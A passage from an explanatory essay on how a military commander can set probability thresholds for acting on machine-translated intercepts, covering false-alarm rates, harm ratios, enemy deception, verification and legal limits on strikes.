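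He can also work backwards from an action to the false-alarm rate it allows. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a single flag justifies taking cover if the software flags no more than about 4.5% of harmless messages, but it justifies a strike only if the software flags no more than about one in 22,000. As with any local error rate, the unit would have to establish this from a sample. About 67 harmless messages without a false alarm would support the limit for taking cover, but the limit for a strike would take about 67,000, so in practice a single machine flag cannot justify a strike on these assumptions.

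A more serious objection is that the commander, who knows his own soldiers but not the family in the farmhouse, may give the family's lives too little weight. If he considers a wrongful strike only twice as bad as a missed one, the threshold falls from 95% to 67%. The formula can't correct this, because it accepts any ratio, but his superiors can use it to work out the ratio a unit is applying. A unit that regularly strikes at 80% is treating a wrongful strike as four times as bad as a missed one (0.8 / 0.2), and they can ask whether they accept that. It would be safer for people who are not under fire to set the ratio in advance. They should also consider how many errors it permits, since 100 strikes that each have a 95% chance of being right will include about five wrongful ones.

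Fear can also distort estimates of probability. The simple rule assumes that probabilities and harms are independent, but *The threshold model revisited* also considers the case in which they are not. Soldiers in the open may think an attack is more likely just because it would be so deadly. The commander can reduce this risk by having someone who is not at the bridge estimate the probability while he judges the harms.

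The enemy may also plant messages. Suppose he sends one fake attack order for every real one. The chance that a message flagged by one system is real barely changes, from 8.3% to 7.6%, because most false alarms are still machine errors. But if two independent systems both flag the message, the chance that it is real falls from 89% to 47%, because both translate the fake order correctly. Better decoding can't solve this, and neither can a language analyst who only confirms the words. The commander needs evidence that the enemy would find hard to fake, such as drone video of men loading a mortar.

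He should also consider what the enemy would gain from his response. The enemy gains little from a fake message that sends a patrol into a ditch for an hour, although sending one every night can exhaust the soldiers or teach them to ignore warnings. The enemy may gain a great deal if a fake message makes an army bomb a farmhouse, so the risk of deception is another reason to demand more evidence for irreversible actions.

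Finally, a large enough military advantage could lower the formula's threshold to 30%, but the duty to verify a target and the presumption that a person is a civilian would still apply. The formula only helps the commander choose among actions the law allows, so a strike can be unlawful even if the probability exceeds the calculated threshold. The calculation may still be useful to a lawyer, for example by showing that a five-minute check would have had almost no downside.

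### When nobody can estimate a rate

Sometimes a commander can't estimate even a rough range, for instance when a patrol picks up a dialect that its software has never processed. For minor precautions, he can then assume that the message may well be right. For a strike or an arrest, he can assume that it adds nothing, and act only if the other evidence is sufficient on its own. He can use the message as a reason to look at the farmhouse, but not as part of the proof that the people inside are attackers.

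Under this cautious rule, the unit will sometimes receive a correct message and not strike, even though a strike would have prevented an attack. The patrol's losses should be smaller if it takes cover each time, but some attackers will still escape. A commander who finds that unacceptable needs better evidence about the software, which his unit can begin to collect by keeping the recordings and noting what happened after each message.

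Some evidence does not depend on the translation. Direction finding can show whether the radio has moved towards the bridge, and call records can show whether its user normally transmits at this hour. A drone can show how many people are at the farmhouse. If the operator checks this evidence before he tells his colleagues what the message supposedly says, they are less likely to see an attack just because they expect one.

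Mikhass, a Ukrainian soldier, heard the order about tea bags and warned of shelling. His interpretation had no published error rate, but if he had been wrong, the men who took cover would have lost only a few minutes.
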